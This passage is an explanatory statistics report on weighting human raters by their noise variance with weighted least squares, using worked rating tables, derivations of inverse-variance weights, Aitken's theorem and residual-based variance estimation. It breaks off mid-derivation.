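# Weighting Raters by Their Noise: Weighted Least Squares for Combining Human Judgements

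## Ratings, raters and the errors to be reduced

Weighted least squares is a statistical method for fitting a model to observations that differ in precision. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of the squared gaps between model and data. The weighted version first multiplies each squared gap by a weight, which is larger for more precise observations. The method applies to human judgement whenever several people rate the same things, such as video clips or wines. Some raters are steady and others erratic, and a combined score that gives the steady ones more weight can be closer to the truth than a plain average, which weights every rater equally. Recommendation P.910, the International Telecommunication Union's standard for subjective video tests, includes a procedure of this kind, according to the Video Quality Experts Group's page *Statistical Analysis Methods (SAM)*.

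Weights can reduce some of the errors in a set of ratings and do nothing about others, so the errors need separating first.

### What goes into a rating

Call each thing that people rate an item. The additive model treats a rating as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \theta_j + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $i$ gives to item $j$, $\theta_j$ is the true item value, and $b_i$ is the rater bias, a constant tendency to rate higher or lower than others. The noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is an error that averages zero and changes from one rating to the next. *Subject Bias* (Janowski and Pinson, 2014) proposed this equation for video tests, and *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) gave each rater a separate level of noise.

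Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each give three clips a score out of ten. Each cell shows the rating, followed by the true item value, rater bias and noise that add up to it. In practice, we never see all three of these parts.

| Rater | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 = 4 + 2 + 0 | 9 = 6 + 2 + 1 | 9 = 8 + 2 − 1 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 = 4 − 1 + 1 | 4 = 6 − 1 − 1 | 7 = 8 − 1 + 0 | 5 |
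| Cleo | 5 = 4 − 1 + 2 | 2 = 6 − 1 − 3 | 8 = 8 − 1 + 1 | 5 |
| Plain average | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Ana rates every clip two points too high, while Ben and Cleo each rate every clip one point too low. Cleo also misjudges clip 2 by three points, and this error alone makes clips 1 and 2 tie in the plain average, although their true values differ by two points.

The model assumes that each item has a true value. Psychological testing makes the same assumption. OnlineStatBook's *True Score* describes a theoretical score without error, which the mean of thousands of repeated tests would approximate, and distinguishes it from validity, which is whether the test measures the right thing. A clip's $\theta_j$ is likewise whatever remains after rater bias and noise are removed. If every viewer overrates clips with pretty scenery, that shared overrating is part of $\theta_j$.

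The noise, by contrast, is easy to observe. In *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment*, Janowski and Pinson (2015) showed 28 people some of the same clips three or six times without telling them. On a scale with only five levels, the least consistent person repeated their own most common answer 50% of the time and the most consistent 82%. The noise term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ also includes stable preferences that affect only some clips. A viewer may reliably dislike football, for example. With one rating per person per clip, nobody can separate such preferences from inconsistency.

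This report uses different terms from *Noise*, the 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* lists the book's three types of noise: level noise (people differ in their average response), pattern noise (people differ in their response to particular cases) and occasion noise (one person's responses differ from day to day). In the additive model, level noise is the spread of rater biases, and only pattern noise and occasion noise belong to $\varepsilon_{ij}$.

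### How much raters differ in their noise

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A rater's noise variance, $\sigma_i^2$, is the variance of that person's errors after removing the constant bias. Cleo's three errors in the table were 2, −3 and 1, with an average square of about 4.7. The average square is about 0.7 for both Ana and Ben. These figures only illustrate the definition, because three errors are far too few to establish anyone's long-run variance.

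The noise is homoskedastic when all raters have the same noise variance and heteroskedastic when their variances differ. Precision is a reason to prefer one rater's scores to another's only if the noise is heteroskedastic.

Real panels are heteroskedastic to varying degrees. Across the nine video datasets in Janowski and Pinson's 2014 paper, all on five-point scales, the most uniform panel had 24 viewers with estimated noise standard deviations between 0.51 and 0.68. In the largest panel, with 213 viewers, the range was 0.43 to 1.18. The noisiest viewer in that panel therefore had about seven and a half times the noise variance of the least noisy, though the extremes of 213 estimates partly reflect chance. Viola and Janowski (2025), in *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments*, fitted distributions to 423 such estimates from laboratory tests. In their fit, the typical noise standard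 deviation is about 0.65, and 95% of raters fall between roughly 0.45 and 0.95. Rater biases had a standard deviation of 0.34, so in these laboratories noise was a larger source of disagreement than generosity or strictness.

Viola and Janowski also round every simulated score to a whole number and keep it between 1 and 5, as a real rating form does. The additive equation omits both steps. It is a reasonable approximation in the middle of the scale but a worse one at the ends, where a viewer who wants to give a score above "excellent" cannot.

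### The zero point is a convention

Add one point to every true item value in the table and take one point off every rater bias. The clips are now worth 5, 7 and 9, the biases are +1, −2 and −2, and all nine ratings are exactly what they were. No quantity of ratings can decide between the two accounts. Biases and item values are therefore knowable only up to a constant, and an analyst has to choose the constant. Li and colleagues make the usual choice, which is to require that the biases sum to zero:

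$$\sum_i b_i = 0$$

The convention doesn't affect comparisons between items, since the gap between clip 1 and clip 3 is four points either way, but it does affect each item's absolute level. Li and colleagues note that it amounts to assuming the panel is a fair sample of viewers, rather than a group of experts who all mark low. If the panel is such a group, every estimated item value will be too low, and no one can detect this from the ratings.

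Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* describes an insurer whose executives expected about 10% variability among underwriters and found about 55%. Kahneman's point was that disagreement can be measured without knowing the correct answer to any case, by giving everyone the same cases. Weighting by noise variance relies on this kind of measurement, which cannot detect an error that the whole panel shares, so the weights offer no protection against one.

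### The plain average as a least-squares fit

To fit the additive model by ordinary least squares, choose item values and biases that minimise

$$S = \sum_i \sum_j (y_{ij} - \theta_j - b_i)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta_j$ to zero gives $\sum_i (y_{ij} - \theta_j - b_i) = 0$. With $I$ raters, all of whom rated the item, this rearranges to

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i (y_{ij} - \hat b_i)$$

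where the hats mark estimates. The least-squares item value is the plain average of the ratings after subtracting each rater's bias. The same step for $b_i$ makes the estimated bias the average gap between that rater's scores and the item values.

When every rater rates every item and the biases sum to zero, subtracting the biases doesn't change an item's mean rating, so that mean is the item's estimated value. A rater's estimated bias is the rater's mean rating minus the grand mean. For the three clips, the estimated values are 5, 5 and 8, and the estimated biases are +2, −1 and −1. The biases happen to be exactly right, but the first two item values are each off by one.

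Subtracting biases is still useful in a complete table because it removes scatter unrelated to the items. Janowski and Pinson compared all pairs of clips within six of their datasets before and after the subtraction. The means did not change, but 2.69% of the pairs became statistically distinguishable, while 0.08% became indistinguishable.

When some ratings are missing, subtracting the raters' biases also changes the item values. If Cleo had skipped clip 2, Ana's and Ben's true biases would raise the average of their two ratings by half a point, and an analyst would have to subtract that.

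This algebra doesn't require equal noise variances, but whether $S$ is the right thing to minimise depends on them, because $S$ counts a squared gap from Cleo as much as one from Ben. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Weighted and Generalized Least Squares* (2015) prove that when the noise variances are equal and the errors are uncorrelated, the unweighted fit has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that is linear in the data. When the variances differ, the unweighted fit is still unbiased but no longer the most precise.

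A residual is an observed rating minus the rating that the fitted model predicts. In a complete table, the prediction is the rater's mean plus the item's mean minus the grand mean, the formula in LibreTexts' *Two-Factor ANOVA model with n = 1 (no replication)*. For Ana on clip 1, the prediction is 8 + 5 − 6 = 7, and she gave a 6, so the residual is −1. Larger models calculate the prediction differently, but the definition of a residual stays the same. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of the Community Notes system, in which users rate notes attached to social media posts, subtracts from each rating an overall mean, a term for the user, a term for the note and a product of two further terms that captures how the user's viewpoint matches the note.

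A rater's residuals can differ from their true errors. Ana's residuals are −1, 2 and −1, where the true errors were 0, 1 and −1. Ben's are all zero, though Ben made two errors. Cleo's are 1, −2 and 1. Cleo's slip on clip 2 lowered that clip's average, so part of the slip appears as a positive residual for Ana. Judged by residuals alone, Ana and Cleo look equally noisy and Ben looks perfect. The effect is extreme here because there are only three clips, but anyone who estimates noise variances from residuals has to account for it.

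### Estimation error and prediction error

The usual measure of how far an estimate falls from the truth is mean squared error, the average of the squared difference over many imagined repetitions of the rating exercise. It splits into two pieces:

$$E\big[(\hat\theta_j - \theta_j)^2\big] = \big(E[\hat\theta_j] - \theta_j\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)$$

An estimate's error is the difference between the estimate and its long-run average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because the first difference averages zero. The mean squared error is therefore the variance of the estimate plus its squared bias. Bias here belongs to an estimate and not to a person, although the two coincide when the estimate is a single person's rating. A rater with a bias of 2 and a noise variance of 1 has a mean squared error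 of 4 + 1 = 5, the same as an unbiased rater with a noise variance of 5.

A panel of three raters makes the arithmetic easy to follow and serves as the standard example from here on. All three are unbiased, their errors are independent, and their noise variances are

$$\sigma_1^2 = 1, \qquad \sigma_2^2 = 4, \qquad \sigma_3^2 = 9$$

The ninefold spread is somewhat wider than in the laboratory panels above. Because the raters are unbiased, the mean squared error of any weighted average of the three is its variance. The plain average gives each rater's error a weight of one third, so its variance is (1 + 4 + 9)/9, or about 1.56. Rater 1's rating alone has a variance of 1, so adding the other two at equal weight makes the estimate worse. Weights proportional to one over each noise variance would reduce the variance to about 0.73.

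That figure is the estimation error, the mean squared error of the combined estimate against the true item value. Prediction error is the mean squared error in predicting a rating that played no part in the fit. If rater $i$ of the panel gives the item a fresh rating, with fresh noise, the prediction error is

$$E\big[(y_{ij}^{\text{new}} - \hat\theta_j)^2\big] = \sigma_i^2 + E\big[(\hat\theta_j - \theta_j)^2\big]$$

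(For a biased rater, one would first add the bias back to the prediction.) *Modeling Basics* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2015) calls the first term irreducible error. No choice of weights can reduce it, because even someone who knew the item's true value exactly would miss the new rating by that rater's own noise.

Better weights therefore reduce prediction error by a much smaller proportion than estimation error. Replacing the panel's equal weights with the best ones cuts estimation error by 53%, from 1.56 to 0.73, but cuts the error in predicting a new rating from rater 3 by only 8%, from 10.56 to 9.73. A simulation in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff*, a textbook chapter, shows the same pattern in ordinary curve fitting. Two curves fitted to the same noisy data had similar prediction errors at the test point, 0.110 and 0.121, although the second curve's estimation error was more than two and a half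 times the first's (0.0102 against 0.0039). Analysts who lack the true item values often have only held-out ratings to check against, so a large gain in accuracy can look small to them.

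## Why inverse-variance weights lower the error

Suppose an analyst knows every rater's noise variance exactly, has removed the rater biases, and has good reason to treat the raters' errors as independent. The analyst then only has to choose how much weight to give each rater.

### Deriving the weights

Take two raters, and give the first a weight of $w$ and the second a weight of $1-w$. Each rating is the true item value plus an error that averages zero, so the combined estimate is unbiased whatever $w$ is, and its variance is

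$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$$

As *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) points out, this is a quadratic in $w$ that opens upward, so it has a single lowest point. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2} = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

With noise variances of 1 and 4, the first rater should get a weight of 0.8.

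For any number of raters, call the weights $u_i$. The variance to minimise is $\sum_i u_i^2\sigma_i^2$, and the weights must sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, builds that constraint into the function to be minimised. *Federated Causal Inference* (2024), a paper on pooling treatment effects from separate studies, sets the problem up this way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i u_i^2\sigma_i^2 + \lambda\Big(1-\sum_i u_i\Big)$$

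The derivative with respect to $u_i$ is $2u_i\sigma_i^2 - \lambda$. Setting it to zero gives $u_i = \lambda/(2\sigma_i^2)$, so each weight is proportional to one over the rater's noise variance. Because the weights sum to one,

$$u_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\min} = \frac{1}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

The quantity $2u_i\sigma_i^2$ is the rate at which the total variance rises as rater $i$'s weight rises. At the best weights this rate is the same for every rater. If it weren't, moving a little weight from a rater with a high rate to one with a low rate would reduce the variance.

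A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that these weights are the best, but a short calculation does. Change each weight by some amount $d_i$, where the changes sum to zero so that the weights still sum to one. The variance becomes

$$\sum_i (u_i+d_i)^2\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2} + \sum_i d_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

The cross term $2\sum_i u_i\sigma_i^2 d_i$ vanishes because $u_i\sigma_i^2$ is the same for every rater and the $d_i$ sum to zero. The last sum is positive unless every $d_i$ is zero, so any other set of weights gives a higher variance. The extra variance grows with the square of the errors in the weights, so small errors add little.

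### The three-rater panel

The panel's noise variances are 1, 4 and 9. Their inverses are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, which sum to 49/36. The smallest possible variance is therefore 36/49, or about 0.73, and the weights are 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49. Each rater contributes the squared weight times the noise variance to the total:

| Rater | Noise variance | Equal weight | Contribution to variance | Inverse-variance weight | Contribution to variance |
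|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 1 | 1.56 | 1 | 0.73 |

In the plain average, rater 3 accounts for nearly two thirds of the error variance. With inverse-variance weights, the variance is much smaller, and most of it comes from rater 1. The standard deviation of the combined estimate's error falls from 1.25 to 0.86 points on the rating scale.

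The University of Toronto's *Weighted Least Squares and Generalized Least Squares* (2020) gives an example that helps explain why raters 2 and 3 are worth using even though rater 1 is much better. Several classes of different sizes rate their teaching, and the analyst has only each class's mean. If individual students' ratings have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of a class of $n$ students has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so inverse-variance weights are proportional to class size. The weighted mean of the class means is then the mean of all the students' ratings, including those from the smallest classes.

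The panel works the same way. If individual students' ratings have a variance of 36, rater 1 is as precise as the mean of 36 students, rater 2 as the mean of nine, and rater 3 as the mean of four. The best weighted mean is equivalent to averaging all 49 students. Using rater 1 alone would discard 13 of them, and the plain average gives the mean of four students the same weight as the mean of 36.

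With the right weights, adding rater 2 to rater 1 reduces the estimate's variance from 1 to 0.80, and adding rater 3 reduces it to 0.73. With equal weights, the same additions raise it from 1 to 1.25 and then to 1.56. A second rater at equal weight improves on the first alone only if the second's noise variance is less than three times the first's. Every additional rater increases $\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2$, so with correct weights and independent errors, no rater makes the estimate worse. The benefit can be tiny, though, since a fourth rater with a noise variance of 100 would only reduce the variance from 0.735 to 0.729.

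Noisy raters clearly deserve less weight, but it is less clear why the weights should be $1/\sigma_i^2$ rather than, say, $1/\sigma_i$, a question that Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes also raise. The derivation answers it, and the panel shows how much the choice matters:

| Weights proportional to | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.56 |
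| $1/\sigma_i$ | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| $1/\sigma_i^2$ | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| $1/\sigma_i^4$ | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Rater 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Weights of $1/\sigma_i$ differ too little between precise and noisy raters, but they still achieve about four fifths of the possible reduction in error. Weights of $1/\sigma_i^4$ differ too much and achieve about the same reduction.

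### How much there is to gain

The plain average of $I$ raters has variance $\frac{1}{I^2}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$. Dividing this by the smallest possible variance gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{plain}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\min}} = \Big(\frac{1}{I}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{I}\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)$$

The ratio of the plain average's error variance to the weighted mean's is the mean noise variance times the mean of the inverse noise variances. For the panel, it is 4.67 × 0.454, or about 2.12. A plain average would therefore need about 2.12 times as many raters, with the same mix of noise levels, to match the weighted mean.

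The ratio is never below one. Multiplying out the two sums gives a term $\sigma_i^2/\sigma_k^2$ for every ordered pair of raters, all divided by $I^2$. A rater paired with themselves contributes 1. Two different raters contribute a number $r$ and its reciprocal $1/r$, and

$$r + \frac{1}{r} = 2 + \frac{(r-1)^2}{r}$$

which is at least 2. The $I^2$ terms therefore add up to at least $I^2$, and they equal it only if $r = 1$ for every pair, which means that all the noise variances are equal. In that case the inverse-variance weights are equal too, and the weighted mean is the plain average.

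The gain from weighting can be measured by the ratio of the unweighted mean's variance to the weighted mean's. Doubling every rater's noise variance leaves this ratio unchanged, so the gain depends on the relative differences between raters' variances, not their overall level. For a given smallest variance $m$ and largest variance $M$, the ratio is greatest when half the raters are at each extreme, where it equals $(m+M)^2/(4mM)$. In the most uniform of Janowski and Pinson's video panels, the estimated noise standard deviations ran from 0.51 to 0.68, so the ratio could be at most about 1.09, and even perfect weights would reduce the variance by no more than 8%.

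Typical laboratory panels are a little more promising. Viola and Janowski's fit put 95% of raters' noise standard deviations between about 0.45 and 0.95. If the logarithms of those standard deviations follow a bell curve, the ratio in a large panel is about 1.16, so weighting lowers the error as much as adding 16% more raters to a plain average would. That gain is useful if raters are expensive, but it is much smaller than the doubling in the three-rater example. Larger gains are more likely where raters' noise differs more, as it might in an online crowd that mixes careful and careless people.

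Raters can also differ in how strongly they respond to quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, study a model in which every rater has the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, but a rater's score moves by $\rho_i$ points when an item's true value moves by one. Dividing the score by $\rho_i$ puts it back on the item's scale and makes its noise variance $\sigma^2/\rho_i^2$. Someone who responds twice as strongly is therefore worth four times the weight on that scale. They compare the best estimate with one that multiplies every rater's unscaled score by the same number, and find that the ratio of the variances is

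$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\rho_i)}{\bar\rho^{\,2}}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the mean response. Again the ratio is at least one, and equals one only when the raters are alike. If three raters had responses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, equal treatment would cost 17% in variance. Goyal and colleagues accept the classical case for inverse-variance weights, although they argue against using them in Community Notes.

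### The same gain in prediction error

Prediction error falls by a smaller proportion, because it also includes the noise in the new rating. If rater 2 of the panel, whose noise variance is 4, rates the item again, the prediction error is 5.56 with the plain average and 4.73 with the weighted mean, which is 15% lower.

The absolute drop, about 0.82, is the same whichever rater gives the new rating. In a realistic panel the proportional drop is much smaller, because averaging over many people has already made the estimation error small. With 24 raters from the typical laboratory distribution, perfect weights would cut estimation error by about 13%, but would reduce the error in predicting a typical person's new rating by only about 0.6%, from roughly 0.441 to 0.439.

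### Weighted least squares as rescaled ordinary least squares

So far there has been one item at a time, with the biases already removed. To estimate all the item values and biases together, weighted least squares minimises

$$S_w = \sum_i\sum_j \frac{(y_{ij}-\theta_j-b_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} = \sum_i\sum_j \Big(\frac{y_{ij}}{\sigma_i}-\frac{\theta_j}{\sigma_i}-\frac{b_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2$$

The expression on the right is an ordinary sum of squares for rescaled data. Each rating can be written as a row of a table, with one column for the score and one for each item and each rater. The item and rater columns contain a one if the rating involves that item or rater and a zero otherwise. Dividing every entry in a row by that rater's $\sigma_i$ makes the error $\varepsilon_{ij}/\sigma_i$, which has a variance of one for every rater. The rescaled noise is therefore homoskedastic, and ordinary least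 squares is again the right method. The ones have to be divided too, because dividing only the score would change what is being estimated. If rater 3, with $\sigma_3 = 3$, gives a 6, the rescaled score is 2, and the model has to match it with one third of the item value plus one third of the rater's bias.

This also explains why people often confuse $1/\sigma_i$ with $1/\sigma_i^2$. Dividing a rater's row by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ multiplies the squared residual by $1/\sigma_i^2$, which is the weight. Software usually takes the weight as input. In the statistical language R, for example, the standard regression function takes a list of inverse variances, according to Statistics LibreTexts' *Weighted Least Squares*. A user who entered the variances instead would give the noisiest raters the most influence.

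The estimates depend only on the relative sizes of the variances, so variances of 10, 40 and 90 give the same weights as 1, 4 and 9. The absolute sizes are needed to calculate how precise the estimates are.

Setting the derivative of $S_w$ with respect to $\theta_j$ to zero gives the weighted mean of the ratings after subtracting the estimated biases. In the corresponding equation for $b_i$, the rater's weight appears in every term and cancels. If every rater rates every item and the biases sum to zero, each estimated bias is therefore the same as before, the rater's mean $\bar y_i$ minus the grand mean $\bar y$, and the item values are

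$$\hat\theta_j = \bar y + \sum_i u_i\,(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)$$

The method subtracts each rater's own average from their scores before combining them. With unequal weights, skipping this step would shift every item's combined score by the same amount, because the raters' weighted biases no longer cancel.

Ana, Ben and Cleo rated the three clips with average squared errors of 2/3, 2/3 and 14/3, so the formula gives them weights of 7/15, 7/15 and 1/15.

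| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True item value | 4 | 6 | 8 | |
| Plain average | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 0.19 |

Cleo's misjudgement of clip 2 no longer makes clips 1 and 2 tie. The estimate for clip 3 gets slightly worse, since weighting improves estimates on average but not in every case. The example makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the weights come from the errors themselves, which no analyst can see.

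A simulation in Carnegie Mellon University's notes tests the method in ordinary line fitting, again with known variances. It drew 150 data points 10,000 times, with noise that grew towards both ends of the horizontal axis. Across the repetitions, the slope had a standard deviation of 0.42 with ordinary least squares and 0.17 with weighted least squares, a sixfold reduction in variance. The notes' code weights each point by one over the standard deviation of its noise, so inverse-variance weights would have reduced the variance further. For the unweighted fit to one set of data, the software's formula, which assumes equal variances, gave a standard error of 0.19 for the slope, less than half the true figure.

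### Aitken's theorem

The derivation compared weighted means of one item's ratings. In the mid-1930s the mathematician Alexander Aitken proved a much more general result, which covers every coefficient in a regression at once. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2022), in *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?*, set out its conditions. The data follow a linear model $Y = X\beta + e$, where $X$ is a fixed table of predictors with no redundant columns and $\beta$ holds the unknown coefficients. The errors $e$ average zero, and their covariance matrix (the table of every error's variance and every pair's covariance) is $\sigma^2\Sigma$, where the analyst knows $\Sigma$ but may not know the multiplier $\sigma^2$. The theorem concerns the generalised least-squares estimate

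$$\hat\beta_{\text{GLS}} = (X'\Sigma^{-1}X)^{-1}X'\Sigma^{-1}Y$$

Weighting by inverse variance gives the estimate with the smallest variance among all estimates that are linear in the data and unbiased, both for each coefficient and for any weighted sum of coefficients.

For ratings, the coefficients are the item values and the rater biases, and requiring the biases to sum to zero removes the redundant column. The difference between two clips is a weighted sum of coefficients, so the weights that best estimate each clip are also the best for comparing clips. When the errors are uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ is diagonal and the formula becomes weighted least squares with inverse-variance weights. When the variances are also equal, it becomes ordinary least squares, which is the case covered by the older Gauss–Markov theorem.

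The University of Toronto's slides give a quick proof of the general result by multiplying the whole model by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the matrix version of dividing each row by its standard deviation. The rescaled errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so by the Gauss–Markov theorem, ordinary least squares is best for the rescaled data. Any linear estimate from the original data is also a linear estimate from the rescaled data, so it can't do better.

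The theorem requires only that the errors average zero and have the stated variances and covariances. They don't have to be independent or normally distributed. This is important for ratings, because a score on a five-point scale cannot have normally distributed errors. *Auditing the Auditors* cites the classical result to justify weighting Community Notes users by inverse variance, and those users choose from only three ratings.

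The result covers only linear, unbiased estimates, and a biased estimate can have a smaller mean squared error. For example, an estimate that is always 5, whatever the ratings, has zero variance. For an item whose true value is 5.5, its mean squared error is 0.25, well below the panel's 0.73, but for an item whose true value is 9, it is 16.

Economists have recently argued about whether the theorem needs the word "linear". In 2022 Bruce Hansen published a version in *Econometrica* that dropped the word but required estimates to be unbiased for every possible covariance matrix of the errors. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer proved that only linear estimates meet this requirement, so the new theorem is equivalent to the old one. A looser requirement also allows non-linear estimates. *What Estimators Are Unbiased For Linear Models?* (Lei and Wooldridge, 2022) describes work from the 1960s by Theodore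 Anderson, who showed that adding quadratic terms to a least-squares estimate can reduce its variance for some error distributions.

The median is a widely used non-linear estimator, and it is unbiased whenever the errors are symmetric. *Material Facts Obscured in Hansen's Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem* (2022) therefore goes too far in dismissing the issue on the ground that all non-linear estimators in practical use are biased in finite samples. If equally noisy raters had errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than a bell curve does, the median of a large panel would have about half the variance of the mean. Inverse-variance weighting would give the mean in this case, because it makes the best use of the variances but ignores the shape of the errors.

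Normally distributed errors remove this limitation. If the errors are also independent, the logarithm of the probability density of an item's ratings, given its true value, is

$$\text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(y_{ij}-b_i-\theta_j)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the rating errors are normal, the value of $\theta_j$ that makes the ratings most probable is the one that minimises the weighted sum of squares, so the inverse-variance weighted mean is the maximum likelihood estimate. It also has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate, linear or not. Normality also makes exact confidence intervals possible. For the panel, the weighted mean plus or minus 1.96 × 0.86, or about 1.7 points, covers the true item value 95% of the time. The weights, the minimum-variance formula and the ratio of 2.12 do not require normality.

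Knowing $\Sigma$ is a harder condition to meet. We can tell the relative precision of a class's mean from the class's size, but we have no comparable way to tell how precise Cleo is. Statistics LibreTexts advises that analysts should probably not use weighted least squares when the structure of the variances is unknown, but the University of Toronto's slides say that a good estimate of the matrix works in large samples.

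## Estimating each rater's variance from residuals

An analyst usually has only the ratings as evidence of how precise Cleo is, and can use the size of Cleo's residuals to set Cleo's weight.

### The two-stage estimate

The simplest procedure fits the model twice, first without weights and then with them:

1. Fit the additive model by ordinary least squares, which gives every item a value and every rater a bias.
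2. Subtract the model's prediction from each rating to get the residuals.
3. Square the residuals and average them separately for each rater.
4. Take one over each rater's average as that rater's weight.
5. Fit the model again by weighted least squares.

A rater's average squared residual would approach $\sigma_i^2$ as the ratings accumulated if the first fit were perfect, because every residual would then be a true error. The first fit is imperfect but unbiased, even when the noise variances differ, so its residuals are a reasonable place to start.

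Carnegie Mellon University's notes apply the same steps to their line-fitting example. On one dataset with a true slope of −2, the unweighted fit gave −1.59. Weights estimated from the squared residuals gave −1.81, and weights from the known noise levels gave −1.88. The intercept got worse with the estimated weights, falling from 2.6 to 2.04 when the true value was 3. The notes then repeat the steps until the estimates settle, which is riskier with raters than with a smooth curve. The steps need only a prediction for each rating, so they also work with larger models, such as the matrix factorisation behind Community Notes.

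Even if we knew the true item values, we would need many ratings to estimate a rater's variance well. If the errors are normal and a rater scores $J$ items, the standard deviation of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$ times the true variance. That is 47% of the true variance with ten items, 20% with 50, and 11% with the 168 clips in each of the six high-definition tests that Janowski and Pinson analysed.

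### The divisor and missing ratings

"Average the squares" leaves open what to divide by. The fitted bias makes each rater's residuals sum to zero, so once an analyst has seen all but one of them, the last is no longer free to vary. A rater with $J$ ratings therefore has $J-1$ degrees of freedom, and the better estimate is

$$v_i = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_j r_{ij}^2$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the residual. When every rater rates every item, the choice between $J$ and $J-1$ changes all the variances by the same factor and leaves the weights alone.

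When some ratings are missing, the choice of divisor affects the weights. Dividing by the number of ratings understates the variance by 1% for someone who has rated 100 items and by half for someone who has rated two, so the second person gets about twice the weight they should have. If someone has given only one rating, their fitted bias absorbs the whole error, so their estimated variance is zero and their weight is infinite. An analyst therefore has to require a minimum number of ratings before estimating anyone's variance.

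A rater's estimated variance also depends on how many other people rated the same items. Suppose all raters have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the analyst knows their biases. On an item with $m$ raters, the expected squared residual is $\sigma^2(1-1/m)$, because each rating pulls the item's average towards itself. This is $0.9\sigma^2$ with ten raters but $0.5\sigma^2$ with two. Someone who mostly rates obscure items will therefore look almost twice as precise as an equally noisy person who rates popular ones. Dividing each squared residual by $1-1/m$ before averaging removes most of this distortion when the raters have similar noise variances.

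### Why raters in a small panel look alike

When the raters differ, the pull on the average causes a further problem. In a panel of three, each rater supplies a third of the average that the analyst then compares them with. Take rater 1 of the standard panel, whose noise variances are 1, 4 and 9. With the biases removed, rater 1's residual is

$$r_{1j} = \varepsilon_{1j} - \frac{\varepsilon_{1j}+\varepsilon_{2j}+\varepsilon_{3j}}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon_{1j} - \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon_{2j} - \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon_{3j}$$

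The errors are independent, so the expected square is $\frac{4}{9}(1) + \frac{1}{9}(4) + \frac{1}{9}(9)$, or about 1.89. More than half of it comes from rater 3's errors. For rater 3, the same calculation gives $\frac{4}{9}(9) + \frac{1}{9}(1) + \frac{1}{9}(4)$, or about 4.56, roughly half the true variance of 9.

With $I$ raters, a residual contains $1-1/I$ of the rater's own error and $-1/I$ of everyone else's. Squaring and collecting terms gives

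$$E[r_{ij}^2] = \Big(1-\frac{2}{I}\Big)\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{I^2}\sum_k\sigma_k^2$$

Estimating the biases multiplies this by $(J-1)/J$, and dividing by $J-1$ instead of $J$ cancels that factor. The formula shrinks every rater's own variance by the same factor and adds the same constant to each, so the estimates for noisy and precise raters are closer together than their true variances.

| Rater | Noise variance | Expected residual variance | Weight from residual variance | Best weight |
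|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.89 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.56 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

These uncorrected weights still reduce the variance of the combined estimate from 1.56 under equal weights to 0.995, about two thirds of the way to the minimum of 0.73. Adding a constant to every variance moves the weights towards equality. As the constant grows, the estimation error rises steadily from its minimum towards that of the plain average but never exceeds it. Uncorrected weights are therefore never worse than equal ones, provided there are enough items to estimate the residual variances accurately. But with these weights, adding the other two raters barely improves on rater 1 alone, whose variance is 1.00.

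The distortion is mild in a larger panel. In a panel of 24 from the typical laboratory distribution, raters with noise standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.95 differ in noise variance by a factor of about 4.5, and their residual variances would differ by a factor of about 4.1. Few analysts would notice the distortion in the final scores.

### Recovering the true variances

The distortion is a known formula, so an analyst can reverse it. Adding up the residual variances of all the raters gives $(1-1/I)$ times the sum of their noise variances. Substituting that sum back into the formula and solving for one rater gives

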